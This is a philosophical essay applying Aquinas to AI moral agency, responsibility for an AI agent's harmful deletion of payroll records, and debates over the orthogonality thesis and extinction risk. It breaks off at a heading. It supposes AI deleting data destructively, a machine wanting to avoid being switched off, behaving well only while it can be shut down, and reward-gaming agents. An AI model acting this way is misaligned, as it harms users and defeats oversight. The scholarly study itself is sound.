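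Francis gave the example of judges who use a program to help decide whether a prisoner can serve a sentence at home. The program uses information such as the type of offence and the prisoner's behaviour in prison to estimate how likely the prisoner is to reoffend. Francis objected that people can always surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account. This seems the weaker part of his case, because a program can allow for surprises by giving a less confident estimate, and a judge has to make predictions too.

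The distinction still holds despite that problem. Somebody has to decide whether an estimate of 0.3 is low enough by weighing the prisoner's freedom against the danger to other people. A court could automate this step by releasing everyone with an estimate below 0.35. Somebody would then have made the evaluation when they picked that number, without knowing anything about this prisoner.

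## Can an AI system do wrong, and who answers for the harm it causes?

Suppose a clerk at a payroll company asks an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from the database, which the company allows it to do. The agent compares the database with the backup, marks every record as a duplicate because it appears in both, and deletes both copies. As a result, 4,000 people don't get paid that Friday.

The agent caused this harm, but on Aquinas's account it did nothing morally wrong. To find out whether anyone did wrong, we have to ask what the people around it foresaw, intended or neglected.

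### Why the agent isn't guilty

In *Of The Good And Evil Of Human Acts, In General*, a question of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that an outward action is morally good or bad only to the extent that it is voluntary, because the will uses the limbs as instruments. If a clerk types a command that destroys records, any blame falls on her rather than on her fingers, even though her fingers cause the loss.

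Aquinas measures good and evil in actions by reason, so the same kind of outward event can be right, wrong or neither. His example in *Man’s Ultimate End* is killing a man, which can serve justice or satisfy anger. Likewise, one person may delete payroll records because a privacy law requires it, another may delete them to hide a theft, and a flood in the server room may destroy them. The records are gone in all three cases, but only the person hiding the theft has done wrong. If an AI agent has no will, it is no more guilty of deleting the records than the flood is, even though it deletes them in a much more orderly way.

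The agent can still be a bad agent, as a clock that loses ten minutes a day is a bad clock, but it can't be negligent. In *Of Negligence*, Aquinas traces negligence to a slack will, which leaves reason without proper care in commanding what it should. Calling the agent careless is therefore a metaphor.

The Catholic Church drew the same distinction in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025. Comparing a machine with a human being, the note says that "only the latter is truly a moral agent", meaning one who exercises freedom in deciding and accepts the consequences. This seems to be a claim about machines as such. Elsewhere the note says only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, but the sentence on moral agency does not include that qualification.

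### Who answers for the lost records?

Aquinas asks in the *Summa* whether someone who kills by accident is guilty of homicide. He answers that an accident, strictly speaking, is neither intended nor voluntary, so it isn't a sin. But a death can be indirectly voluntary if someone should have removed its cause and didn't. This happens when he was doing something he shouldn't have been doing, or when he didn't take enough care. Someone who does a permitted thing with due care is not guilty, even if a person dies. On one reading of Genesis, Lamech killed a man he mistook for an animal. Aquinas thinks Lamech was guilty because he hadn't been careful enough.

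Foresight also affects how serious a wrong is. In *Whether sin is aggravated by reason of its causing more harm?*, Aquinas distinguishes a murderer, who intends the harm, from a man who takes a short cut through a field knowing that he will trample the crops. Greater harm makes the murderer's act worse directly, and the trespasser's act worse indirectly, because it shows how determined he was to get where he was going.

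Applied to the payroll company, these distinctions give different verdicts on the same loss:

| | Intended the loss | Foresaw it and went ahead | Neglected to prevent it | Took due care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer of the agent | An engineer plants a fault to hurt a client | Tests show that the agent sometimes deletes backups, and the developer sells it without a warning | Nobody tests it on a database that has a backup | The developer tests deletion thoroughly and warns buyers about what it couldn't test |
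| Payroll company | A manager uses the agent to destroy evidence of fraud | The company reads the warning and gives the agent access to the backup to save time | Nobody asks what the agent can delete | The company keeps a second backup out of the agent's reach and checks it monthly, but that copy fails too |
| Clerk | She words her request so as to cause the loss | She sees that the agent will delete both copies and approves, because it is late and she wants to go home | She approves the agent's plan without reading it | She reads the plan, which doesn't mention the backup |

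People in different rows can be guilty at the same time. If the developer's staff skipped a test and the company's staff ignored a warning, each group answers for its own negligence, and neither is less to blame because the other was also negligent.

Giving the instruction doesn't by itself make the loss the clerk's fault. In *Of The Voluntary And The Involuntary*, Aquinas says that we attribute a shipwreck to the helmsman's failure to steer only if he could and should have steered. If the clerk had no way of finding out what the agent could access, or if checking was somebody else's job, she is no more responsible than a passenger on that ship. The same test applies when a company adds an "approve" button to its agent and later blames whoever pressed it.

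People will often say they didn't know an AI system would cause harm. Aquinas excuses an archer who takes proper precautions but hits a passer-by he didn't know was on the road. He doesn't fully excuse someone who could and should have found out, or someone who chooses not to know so that he will have an excuse. A developer that cancels a test because it would have to publish a bad result is choosing not to know in this way.

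### The responsibility gap

The table's last column causes a problem, because if the developer, the company and the clerk all took due care, none of them seems to be to blame, and the agent can't be to blame either.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the *responsibility gap* in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn may not meet this condition, because they can't predict behaviour that depends on what the machine has learned. He thought we would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap. In 2007, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Philosophers still disagree about the gap. Daniel Tigard, for example, argued in 2021 that it doesn't exist, because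 our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to handle such cases.

The Vatican note accepts part of the objection. It is hard to understand how very deep neural networks reach their solutions, which makes it difficult to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. The note calls for someone to be accountable at each stage and for ultimate responsibility to stay with human decision-makers. It assigns responsibility first to those who develop and manage the systems, and then also to those who use them.

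A Thomist can reply to Matthias that people can be negligent without foreseeing a particular accident, and that unpredictability usually increases the care they owe. Someone who lets a large, unfamiliar dog loose in a playground can't predict whether it will bite, or which child. But he knows he can't predict this, and that is a reason to keep the dog on a lead. Likewise, a company that doesn't know what an agent will delete can refuse to let it delete anything. Connecting the agent to the database was a human act, even if nothing the agent did afterwards was one.

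I think this reply covers most of the cases that people worry about, but one of its limits is that "due care" needs a standard. Archers had centuries to work out what precautions to take near a road, while companies have had only a few years to do the same for AI agents. If no standard existed before a loss, saying afterward that a company ought to have known may just be hindsight.

Small faults can also lead to enormous harm. Aquinas says that harm someone neither foresaw nor intended, and which is connected only accidentally with his sin, does not directly make the sin worse. So if the clerk skimmed one page of a long plan, her fault remains small, however many people go unpaid. This seems fair to the clerk, but the 4,000 people have a grievance out of proportion to anyone's guilt. The same can happen if dozens of engineers each make a minor mistake.

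Sometimes everyone will have taken due care. Aquinas would then say that nobody is guilty, as with the archer. He accepts that some harms are accidents, so the gap remains. That is less troubling if we separate guilt from the duty to compensate for a loss. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, he says that someone who borrows a thing for his own benefit must compensate the owner if he loses it, even if he is not at fault. Similarly, the payroll company could owe compensation because it used the agent for profit. This would help the people who weren't paid, although they would still have nobody to blame.

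### Defining moral agency by function

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue that an artificial agent can itself be accountable for what it does, though not responsible for it. Their broad definition of agency doesn't require beliefs or desires, and they count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Holding an artificial agent accountable might mean modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

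A Thomist has no reason to oppose any of these measures, since people also restrain dangerous dogs without thinking them wicked. To that extent, the disagreement is about the word "accountable". But the word matters if the payroll company calls the agent accountable, switches it off, and stops asking who gave it access to the backup.

Christian List, who has also argued that AI could have free will, sets a higher standard with Philip Pettit in their book *Group Agency*. As Dai summarises it, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

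- It faces a choice in which it could do something right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the evidence needed to judge the options.
- It has the control needed to choose between them.

Dai allows that a language model might meet all three when it produces one text instead of another. But she doubts that it controls much beyond its text, because it can write that action A is better than action B without being able to do A. This is a reasonable objection to blaming a chatbot, but it doesn't apply to the payroll agent, which could run the command that deleted the records.

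Dai's objection about punishment applies to both. Holding someone responsible implies that we can shape how they behave in future, for example by imposing a penalty. Engineers can retrain a model, but Dai points out that they first need to know how it ought to behave, which is what they were unsure about. If the model already meets their standard and still causes harm, retraining it towards that standard won't help.

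For a Thomist, the second condition matters most. Suppose the agent wrote in its reasoning, "If both copies go, people may not be paid", and then deleted both copies. If a clerk had done this, the remark would be strong evidence against her. A Thomist has to say that the agent's remark is no evidence of guilt, because the agent didn't understand it. Someone who thinks the agent did understand it should, on Aquinas's principles, start to take seriously the idea of blaming it.

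### Choosing what kind of person to be

Dai prefers the volitional view of agency, which she traces to Aristotle and takes from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Taylor who criticised the essay on torpedoes). He distinguishes *weak evaluation*, in which we ask which option will have the better result, from *strong evaluation*, in which we ask which motive is worthier and what sort of person acting on it would make us. The clerk evaluates weakly if she reads the agent's plan because she would lose an hour on Friday to a mistake, and strongly if she reads it because she doesn't want to be someone who signs things unread. Charles Taylor thinks that only strong evaluators are agents in the full human sense.

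Dai argues that AI fails this test because it has no desire of its own to be one kind of agent or another. Its decisions don't change it either, since running a model doesn't normally alter its internal settings. She considers a possible exception in Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model partly on its own judgements about which answers best fit a list of written principles. This might approximate strong evaluation, but people wrote the principles, so Dai thinks the model's purpose still derives from theirs.

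Taylor illustrates derived purpose with a computer "calculating the payroll". It is doing this only because its users want a payroll. If somebody ran the same program tomorrow to calculate digits of π, the machine would be calculating digits of π.

On this account, as on Aquinas's, AI is not a moral agent. But Aquinas could not argue this from derived purpose, since he thinks that people's last end is derived too. Taylor's example also fits old payroll software better than it fits the agent that wiped the records, since nobody was using the agent to wipe anything. This difficulty doesn't affect the Thomist argument, which depends on the agent's lack of understanding.

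Dai adds that nobody can verify that a system is *not* evaluating strongly. She concludes that, in practice, we should stop looking for responsibility in the machine and treat AI as the outcome of a political process. We would then ask who decided how the system should behave, and whether they had a legitimate way of deciding.

### Could a machine have virtues?

If a clerk can become careful by repeatedly checking things, perhaps an AI agent can too. Tabaczek begins with a deliberately minimal definition of virtue as a stable and reliable disposition to use some power well, which makes its possessor better. He imagines a program that corrects text and learns to recognise words missing from its dictionary. The program has acquired a disposition that improves its work, so it seems to have a virtue in this sense.

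An AI system does not meet the fuller definition of virtue. Aquinas counts understanding and wisdom among the intellectual virtues. Understanding grasps first principles, such as the principle that we should pursue good and avoid evil, and wisdom considers the highest causes, ultimately God. Moral virtues also involve the emotions. Tabaczek argues that virtue belongs to the mind, and that the human mind depends on an immaterial soul, which nobody can build out of matter. In his summary he says AI is highly unlikely to have properly human virtues, but by the end of his argument he says this is impossible in principle.

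Tabaczek does leave room for lesser virtues, which he would call "artificial" or "machine" virtues. A medical system that predicts how treatments will affect a particular patient, and recommends suitable ones, might have machine prudence. He cites similar concessions from Constantinescu and Crisp, who say that AI systems can behave virtuously without being virtuous, and from Schuurman, who speaks of "virtue-by-proxy". Tabaczek recognises that such labels may blur the difference between people and machines, and suggests that new words might be better.

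A payroll agent that reliably checked for a surviving copy before deleting anything would have a kind of machine caution that the company would be right to want, but this caution wouldn't be a virtue in Aquinas's sense. Following Augustine, he defines virtue as a quality that nobody can use badly, and a manager who wanted to destroy evidence without disturbing the rest of the accounts would find a cautious agent useful. The agent's caution is closer to what Aquinas calls an art, which enables someone to do a thing well but doesn't ensure that they do it for a good purpose.

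## Would a machine with a real intellect have to be good?

Most Thomists think no machine will ever have an intellect. Suppose they are wrong, and somebody builds a machine that understands the world better than any human does. On Aquinas's principle that whatever has intellect has will, the machine could choose, and so could do right or wrong. Many people would expect it to do right. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that more intelligent AI would also be safer and more moral.

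### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects that assumption. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. An agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" might therefore, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another whose goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible.

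Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The thesis is quite plausible under this definition. A route planner works as well for a burglar as for a nurse, and a better one would help both.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible. It doesn't imply that most intelligent machines would have bad goals, or that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

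Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent agent might never acquire moral beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. This answers the objection that a very intelligent being would learn what is right and that this knowledge would move it to act. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. His view would also answer the objection, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it.

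Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on one of them over a slight ache on any other day. This may well be irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning around his preference, for example by scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays. In the same way, Bostrom says, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts.

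### What an intellect has to want

Aquinas thinks a being with an intellect can't have just any final goal. In *The Objects of the Will*, a question of the *Summa*, he says the will wants only what seems good. In *The Will*, he says it necessarily wants happiness, just as the intellect necessarily accepts its first principles. He doesn't think this makes the will less free, since nothing outside the will forces it.

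This excludes fewer goals than it seems to. Aquinas says elsewhere in the *Summa* that everyone wants happiness but that people disagree about where to find it, since some look for it in riches and others in pleasure. An intellect could be as badly mistaken as a miser and look for its happiness in paperclips.

In New Advent's *The manner in which the will is moved*, Aquinas also says that the will naturally wants some more specific things, including to know the truth, to exist and to live. He says that we necessarily want to exist and to live, because we can't be happy otherwise. If the same reasoning applies to a machine with an intellect, it would want to go on existing, which could be a problem for anyone who needed to switch it off.

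### Costa's argument

Gonçalo Costa, who publishes an online course on Thomist philosophy, thinks that a machine with a real intellect would be no threat to us. Costa (2026), in *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, starts from films like *The Terminator*, in which a machine becomes self-aware and decides to destroy humanity. He asks why greater intelligence should lead to that decision. His argument goes roughly as follows:

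1. A true intellect can grasp objective moral truths, and an intellect superior to ours would grasp them far more clearly than we do.
2. One of these truths is that exterminating the human race is intrinsically evil. A healthy human being can see this without any argument.
3. The will follows the intellect's judgement of what is good or bad, assuming that passions don't dominate it.
4. So a machine with an intellect superior to ours would not exterminate the human race.

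Costa thinks such a machine is impossible, because matter can't acquire an intellectual soul, but he supposes one for the sake of argument. He blames the plots of these films on *voluntarism*, by which he means the view that the will sets goals without guidance from reason, and reason only works out how to achieve them.

He adds that anyone who disagrees with him seems to be saying that Hitler's conclusions were more rational than those of the Allies. But Bostrom, for one, isn't committed to this, because he claims that a highly intelligent agent could pursue terrible goals and takes no position on whether those goals would be rational. Similarly, someone can plan a bank robbery brilliantly even though robbing the bank is foolish.

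### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Costa and Bostrom may not disagree, because they are talking about different abilities. Costa takes true intelligence to be the capacity to apprehend universals and contemplate the essences of things, which is what Aquinas means by intellect, while Bostrom takes intelligence to be the capacity to find effective means to an end. A machine might be extremely good at finding means without having an intellect. Bostrom could then be right that the machine might have almost any goal, even if Costa is right that a true intellect would be good.

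Costa's argument gives him little reason for the comfort he draws from it. He writes that he can "finally be at rest", because a real artificial intelligence can never exist and would not wipe out humanity if it did. But his argument applies only to machines that have an intellect, and he thinks no machine ever will. It therefore doesn't show that the machines we can build are safe, and Costa himself writes of "the sociopathic blindness of algorithmatized silicon", which suggests that they may not be.

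Some people who accept much of Aquinas may still come to think that machines do understand, so Costa's argument is worth testing on its own terms. He claims that a superior intellect would see moral truths more clearly, which is fairly plausible if there are such truths. It is much less plausible that it would therefore act on them, and Aquinas gives several reasons to doubt this.

### Wanting something as good

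Suppose a factory owner pours used solvent into a river because proper disposal is expensive, and it gets into the wells of a village downstream. He wants to save money, and money is a good thing to have. Aquinas says the will always seeks what a person apprehends as good, and the owner's will does so here. But the thing needn't really be good, Aquinas explains in *The Objects of the Will*. It may be only an apparent good, or a real one that isn't worth the harm done to get it.

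McCluskey's *Thomas Aquinas on Moral Wrongdoing* discusses the philosopher Peter Kivy's question of whether people are capable of "unmotivated malice", which means doing wrong simply because it is wrong, without serving their own interests or anyone else's. Aquinas thinks that nobody can intend evil as such. In *Malice as a Cause of Sin*, he gives the example of a lustful man who would like to have his pleasure without offending God, but who would rather offend God than go without it. The factory owner would probably also prefer to save the money without poisoning anyone.

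A machine could exterminate us in the same way that the factory owner harms the village. It might want the land under our cities, for example, and prefer to get it without killing anybody, but want the land more than it wanted us to live. Costa is right to ask why an intellect would see humanity as an enemy, as the machines in his films do, but neither the factory owner nor this machine has to be an enemy to do harm.

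Costa could reply that a superior intellect would see that the land isn't worth the lives. But Aquinas thinks the will can fail to follow even a correct judgement about what is good, because any good short of happiness has some drawback. In the question on how the will is moved (New Advent edition), he compares the will to sight. Anyone who looks at something coloured all over has to see colour, but if only part of it is coloured, one can look at the other part. Similarly, the will can reject a limited good by attending to what it lacks. Sparing a village is very good, but the factory owner would lose money by it, and he can focus on that loss.

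Even with happiness, Aquinas adds, people can avoid thinking about it at a particular moment, and so not actually will it then.

Costa recognises that most goods don't compel the will. But he says that we necessarily want whatever we perceive as necessary to our happiness, and he might put respect for human life in that category. Aquinas is more cautious, holding in *The Will* that some things are necessarily connected with happiness because through them we hold fast to God, in whom true happiness consists. Yet these things don't compel the will until we see that connection with the certainty that comes from seeing God. Anyone who sees God can no longer turn away from him.

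For Aquinas, then, one kind of knowledge guarantees a good will. But no created intellect can reach it by its own natural power, so making a machine more intelligent would not bring it any closer to that knowledge.

Augustine described the gap between knowing and wanting long before Aquinas. CCEL's *Whether the will is moved by the intellect?* opens with his remark that the intellect "flies ahead" while desire follows slowly or not at all. Aquinas replies that this shows only that the intellect doesn't move the will by necessity, not that it fails to move the will.

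### Why people do wrong

Aquinas traces wrongdoing to three causes: ignorance, passion and malice. He discusses each of them in the *Summa* (Part I-II, questions 76–78), and he thinks that some kind of ignorance is present in every case. Each could explain why the factory owner pours his solvent into the river:

| Cause | Where the fault lies | What he fails to see | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
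| Ignorance | Intellect | That pouring it out is wrong | He never bothered to find out that the solvent is poisonous |
| Passion | Sensitive appetite | That it is wrong here and now | He has just quarrelled with someone in the village and is too angry to think |
| Malice | Will | That the saving isn't worth the harm | He knows that people will fall ill, and calmly decides to save the money |

"Malice" here is a technical term that doesn't require spite. Aquinas says that a will is disordered when it loves a lesser good more than a greater one. For comparison, he describes a man who knowingly has a limb amputated because he loves his life more. The factory owner also knowingly accepts one loss to avoid another, but he has his priorities wrong.

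A superior intellect would remove much ignorance. Such a machine would know that the solvent was poisonous, and probably how many people would drink it. It might also be free of passion, since Aquinas places the passions in the sensitive appetite, which depends on a body. It would then meet Costa's condition that passions don't dominate the will more easily than we do.

Malice, however, doesn't come from a lack of general moral knowledge. The malicious owner knows that poisoning people is wrong. He fails to see only that the gain isn't worth the wrong, and Aquinas denies that this ignorance excuses him. More intelligence might not correct his judgment, because it depends partly on what he loves.

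Aquinas says that malice in people can come from a bad habit or a bodily disorder. It can also appear when something that was holding a person back disappears. For example, someone who has avoided a sin only because he fears hell will commit it without resistance if he stops being afraid. The factory owner may have disposed of his solvent properly for years because inspectors came every month, and started dumping it in the river when the inspections stopped. Similarly, a machine with an intellect might behave well only as long as people could switch it off. We could learn little about its will from its good behaviour until then.

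Aquinas considers malice worse than passion, partly because it lasts. A person who acts in anger soon regrets it when the anger passes, but a bad habit stays. Aquinas therefore follows Aristotle in comparing someone who acts from a bad habit to a person with a chronic disease. He also thinks malice is worse because the malicious person has the wrong attitude to the end itself, on which all their other decisions depend. This is quite close to what Bostrom fears about a machine with a bad final goal. Aquinas even thinks that a mind without a body can go wrong without passion or factual error, as he believes some angels did.

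### How much does the will depend on the intellect?

Costa's argument depends on the will following the intellect closely. Scholars disagree about how closely Aquinas thought it does, and the dispute over whether he was a determinist is part of that disagreement.

In *The Will*, Aquinas ranks the intellect above the will because the intellect's object is simpler and more abstract. But he makes an exception for things greater than the soul, so he thinks it is better to know a stone than to love it, but better to love God than to know him. The intellect and the will also move each other, as when a sick person who wants to get well thinks about how to do so and then chooses a medicine. Aquinas compares the will directing the intellect to a king commanding the governors of his cities. The factory owner can therefore direct his intellect to his accounts and away from the wells.

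In 1270 the bishop of Paris condemned a list of propositions, including the claim that the human will wills and chooses by necessity. The twentieth-century historian Odon Lottin argued that Aquinas gave the will more independence after this. Other scholars think he only changed his wording. Costa's argument fails on either reading, since Aquinas always held that people with working intellects can sin. If the intellect's last judgement determines what the will does, passion, habit or selective attention can still lead that judgement astray. If the judgement doesn't determine what the will does, the will can depart from a correct judgement.

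John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308), a Franciscan theologian, gave the will more independence than Aquinas did, and philosophers usually call him a voluntarist. He agreed that nobody can want something without some idea of it, but denied that the intellect's judgement determines what the will does.

Scotus took from Anselm of Canterbury the idea that the will has two inclinations. The *affection for advantage* draws us to whatever would make us happy or complete. The *affection for justice* draws us to what is good in itself, whether or not we benefit, and lets us avoid pursuing our own advantage too far. The factory owner has both, so he can see exactly what would benefit him and still decide to spare the village.

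Scotus then imagines an angel that has an intellect and the affection for advantage, but no affection for justice. Its will would follow its intellect without fail, as closely as Costa could ask, yet the angel would be completely selfish. It would want its own happiness as intensely as it could, and nobody could blame it for this, because it couldn't do anything else. More intelligence would only make it better at pursuing its own happiness.

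A Thomist can object that Scotus describes the will's natural inclination too narrowly. Aquinas thinks that the will is directed to the good in general, not just the person's own good, and that we can by nature love a greater good more than ourselves. If he is right, a machine with an intellect would at least be capable of caring about us for our own sake. But this capacity would not guarantee that the machine was good, since people have it too and some of them still harm others.

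### Müller and Cannon on reflecting about goals

Philosophers who don't rely on Aquinas have been debating a similar question. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument that AI could lead to human extinction. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

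Müller and Cannon argue that a machine would need general intelligence like ours, only more of it, to escape our control. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find means to a given goal but not to question it. Human beings can question their goals, and sometimes change them on ethical grounds. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that surpassed us in nearly everything could not do the same.

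Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with chess. A chess program looks for the best move. An adult playing against a small child can also consider what the game is for, and may notice that winning isn't the point and let the child win. Müller and Cannon think a machine would need this kind of ability to threaten humanity, because a program that never considered anything beyond the board would be no danger to anyone.

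Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories about dangerous AI, such a machine could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But in those stories it could never work out that winning by bribery is less honourable than winning by skill, or that some things matter more than Go. They find it arbitrary to assume that the machine could do the first kind of reasoning but not the second.

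Müller and Cannon consider two ways of rescuing the argument. The first is that no goal is really better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. In that case, they say, people who warn of extinction can call it a "risk" only by the standards of their own ethics. The second is that the machine would see what was right but not be motivated to do it. They accept that this is possible but say it needs its own defence.

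Unlike Costa, who concludes that we needn't worry, they say that a highly capable machine with merely instrumental intelligence could cause significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

### Dung's defence

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes a machine that knows what is right but doesn't care. He points out that the orthogonality thesis is about how intelligence relates to final goals, not how it relates to moral reasoning. A superintelligent machine might reason about ethics better than anyone, but if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to act on its moral conclusions.

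For the same reason, a machine that could revise its goals might not want to. Dung gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, and his old team would be less likely to win. So given his present goal, changing it would be a mistake. A machine that wants paperclips likewise has a reason to keep wanting them.

One objection is that people revise their goals. Dung replies that our basic goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. He also thinks intelligence and goals could be independent in machines even if they aren't in us.

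Another objection is similar to Costa's argument. It assumes that there are moral truths (*moral realism*), that a superintelligent machine would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it (*moral internalism*). If all three assumptions are true, it seems the machine must have some motivation to act morally. Dung takes this objection seriously because, in a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

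Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give perfect moral advice without ever feeling the slightest inclination to follow it. Internalists can accept that such a person is possible, but they would say that the professor isn't making real moral judgements. Similarly, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

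Costa could likewise say that any machine that exterminated us must have lacked a true intellect. But then his conclusion would be true by definition, and we could no longer use it to predict what a highly capable machine would do.

Dung also offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which engineers can train a program to become very good at earning almost any reward. Some programs learn to collect points in a video game by going round in circles very skilfully. He infers that skill and goals are independent in such systems. This assumes that the reward determines the program's goal, but the agent that ran past the coin shows that a program can learn something other than what its reward was for, although that agent was also good at a pointless task.

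Dung admits that games may be a poor guide. Perhaps only certain rewards could train a machine to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks, and those rewards might also limit what it came to want. The philosopher Peter Railton, citing evidence about psychopaths, suggests that the abilities to respond to facts and to moral considerations may develop together. Dung's summary of his paper also mentions that few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But Philipp Lenard, who won the 1905 Nobel Prize in Physics, did. Cases like his make it hard to believe that intelligence guarantees morality, though they don't show that the two are unrelated.

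Aquinas would probably resist the assumption in Dung's defence that only what serves a machine's existing goals can motivate it. This may well be true of a machine without an intellect. But the will, as Aquinas describes it, is fixed on happiness rather than on anything as limited as paperclips, and a being with a will can ask whether anything else is really worth having. A machine with an intellect could therefore realise that its paperclips weren't worth a human life. It might then stop making them, or it might carry on anyway, as the factory owner does.

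## How could an intellect greater than ours go wrong?

Aquinas believed that angels have far better minds than ours and that some of them turned bad. His account is useful even to readers who don't believe in angels, because he gives them nearly every advantage that people hope a superintelligent machine would have. He then has to explain how an angel could do wrong if will follows intellect.

### A mind without a body

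Aquinas thinks an angel is a mind without a body, so it has no sensitive appetite and therefore no passions. In New Advent's *Question 63. The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, he says that even demons, the angels who fell, are angry only metaphorically.

Angels don't reason step by step either. To see why the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, a student has to draw an extra line and compare angles. An angel that understood what a triangle is would see the conclusion at once. Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, quotes a passage of the *Summa* that compares reasoning to movement and understanding to rest. Aquinas adds there that angels have the same kind of power of knowing as we do, in a perfect form.

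The philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan explains in Public Discourse (2024) that angels also have no need for science, because they understand the natures of things completely from the moment they are created.

This makes the angels' sin hard to explain. The factory owner who poisoned the river could have done it because he was ignorant, angry, or used to putting money first. An angel makes no mistakes about what is good and has no passions, and it has no bad habits before its first sin. The *Summa Contra Gentiles* (translation on CCEL) raises the objection that the will always tends to what the intellect apprehends as good, so there can be no sin without a mistake about the good.

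Aquinas couldn't accept that conclusion, because the Bible speaks of angels who sinned. He also refused to say that demons are evil by nature. A fox is sly by nature, he says, because its nature directs it to a particular good, food, which deceit helps it get. But anything with an intellect is naturally inclined to good in general, which has no evil attached to it. A bad angel must therefore have been good at first and then made a bad choice.

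### The carpenter's ruler

Aquinas answers that there are two ways to sin. One is to choose something bad in itself, such as adultery. This always involves a mistake, because passion or habit makes the act look good at the time. An angel's first sin therefore could not be of this kind.

The other way to go wrong is to choose something good while ignoring a rule that ought to govern the choice. Aquinas's example is someone who prays without regard for the order the Church has laid down. Similarly, a charity's treasurer might give a hospital the money he owes his staff. Helping the hospital is good, and he need not be mistaken about the facts. According to Aquinas, this kind of sin requires "merely absence of consideration of the things which ought to be considered".

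In *On Evil* (*De Malo*), Aquinas compares the sinner to a carpenter who should use a ruler to cut a piece of wood straight. The carpenter does nothing wrong by not using the ruler while he eats lunch, but he is at fault if he then saws without it and cuts crookedly. Similarly, nobody can or must think about moral rules all the time, but a person goes wrong by making a choice without considering them.

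Aquinas thinks that only God's will cannot go wrong, because it has no higher standard to meet. God is like a carpenter whose own hand is the ruler, so that no cut he makes could be crooked. Every other will has a rule outside itself, as a soldier has a commanding officer, and so can depart from it. *Of God and His Creatures* applies this even to the highest angel.

Henri de Lubac, a twentieth-century French Jesuit, follows the argument through Aquinas's career in a chapter of his book *Surnaturel*, published in translation by Church Life Journal. He says Aquinas held that even God could not make a creature that had free choice and was by nature unable to sin, because the idea contradicts itself. God can protect a creature from sinning, but that protection is a gift added to its nature.

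Aquinas revised part of his answer. In his first major work, a commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences* from about 1254–1256, he said that the angel made an error. One passage that Robert Pasnau introduces in Aquinas, *On Fallen Angels*, explains that a thing may seem right to choose under one condition, but not when all the relevant conditions are considered. The treasurer's gift likewise looks right to someone who thinks about the hospital but not the wages. A few years later, in the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas said only that the angel had failed to consider the higher good to which it should have related its own good, and he no longer called this an error of judgement. De Lubac thinks the two answers are the same in substance.

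### What the angel wanted

Aquinas thinks the old tradition that the devil wanted to be God can't be literally right, because an angel would know that becoming God was impossible. Wanting to be God would also amount to wanting not to exist. Aquinas says a donkey doesn't want to be a horse, since it would no longer be itself.

In Aquinas's view, the angel wanted to be *like* God in one respect. God is happy through himself and depends on nobody, whereas an angel can reach its highest happiness, seeing God, only with God's help. Aquinas allows that the angel may have settled for the happiness it could reach by its own powers and turned away from the higher kind, or that it may have wanted the higher kind but insisted on getting it by itself. He cites Anselm's remark that the devil sought what he would have had anyway if he had stood firm.

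Either way, the angel wanted something good. The sin was pride, which Aquinas defines here as refusing to be subject to a superior when one should be. Other vices followed. Something that exists through itself is the cause of things that don't, so in wanting to be self-sufficient, the angel also wanted to rule others. It also wanted to be the only one to excel, so it became envious and resented the good of human beings.

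This order of events partly supports Costa, who argued that a machine with a superior intellect would not exterminate us. Aquinas says that an angel's first sin can't be a choice of something evil in itself, and exterminating humanity is evil in itself. But the demons of Christian tradition do harm people. On Aquinas's account, their hostility grew out of an earlier choice that had nothing to do with us and aimed at something good.

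### Why it never changed its mind

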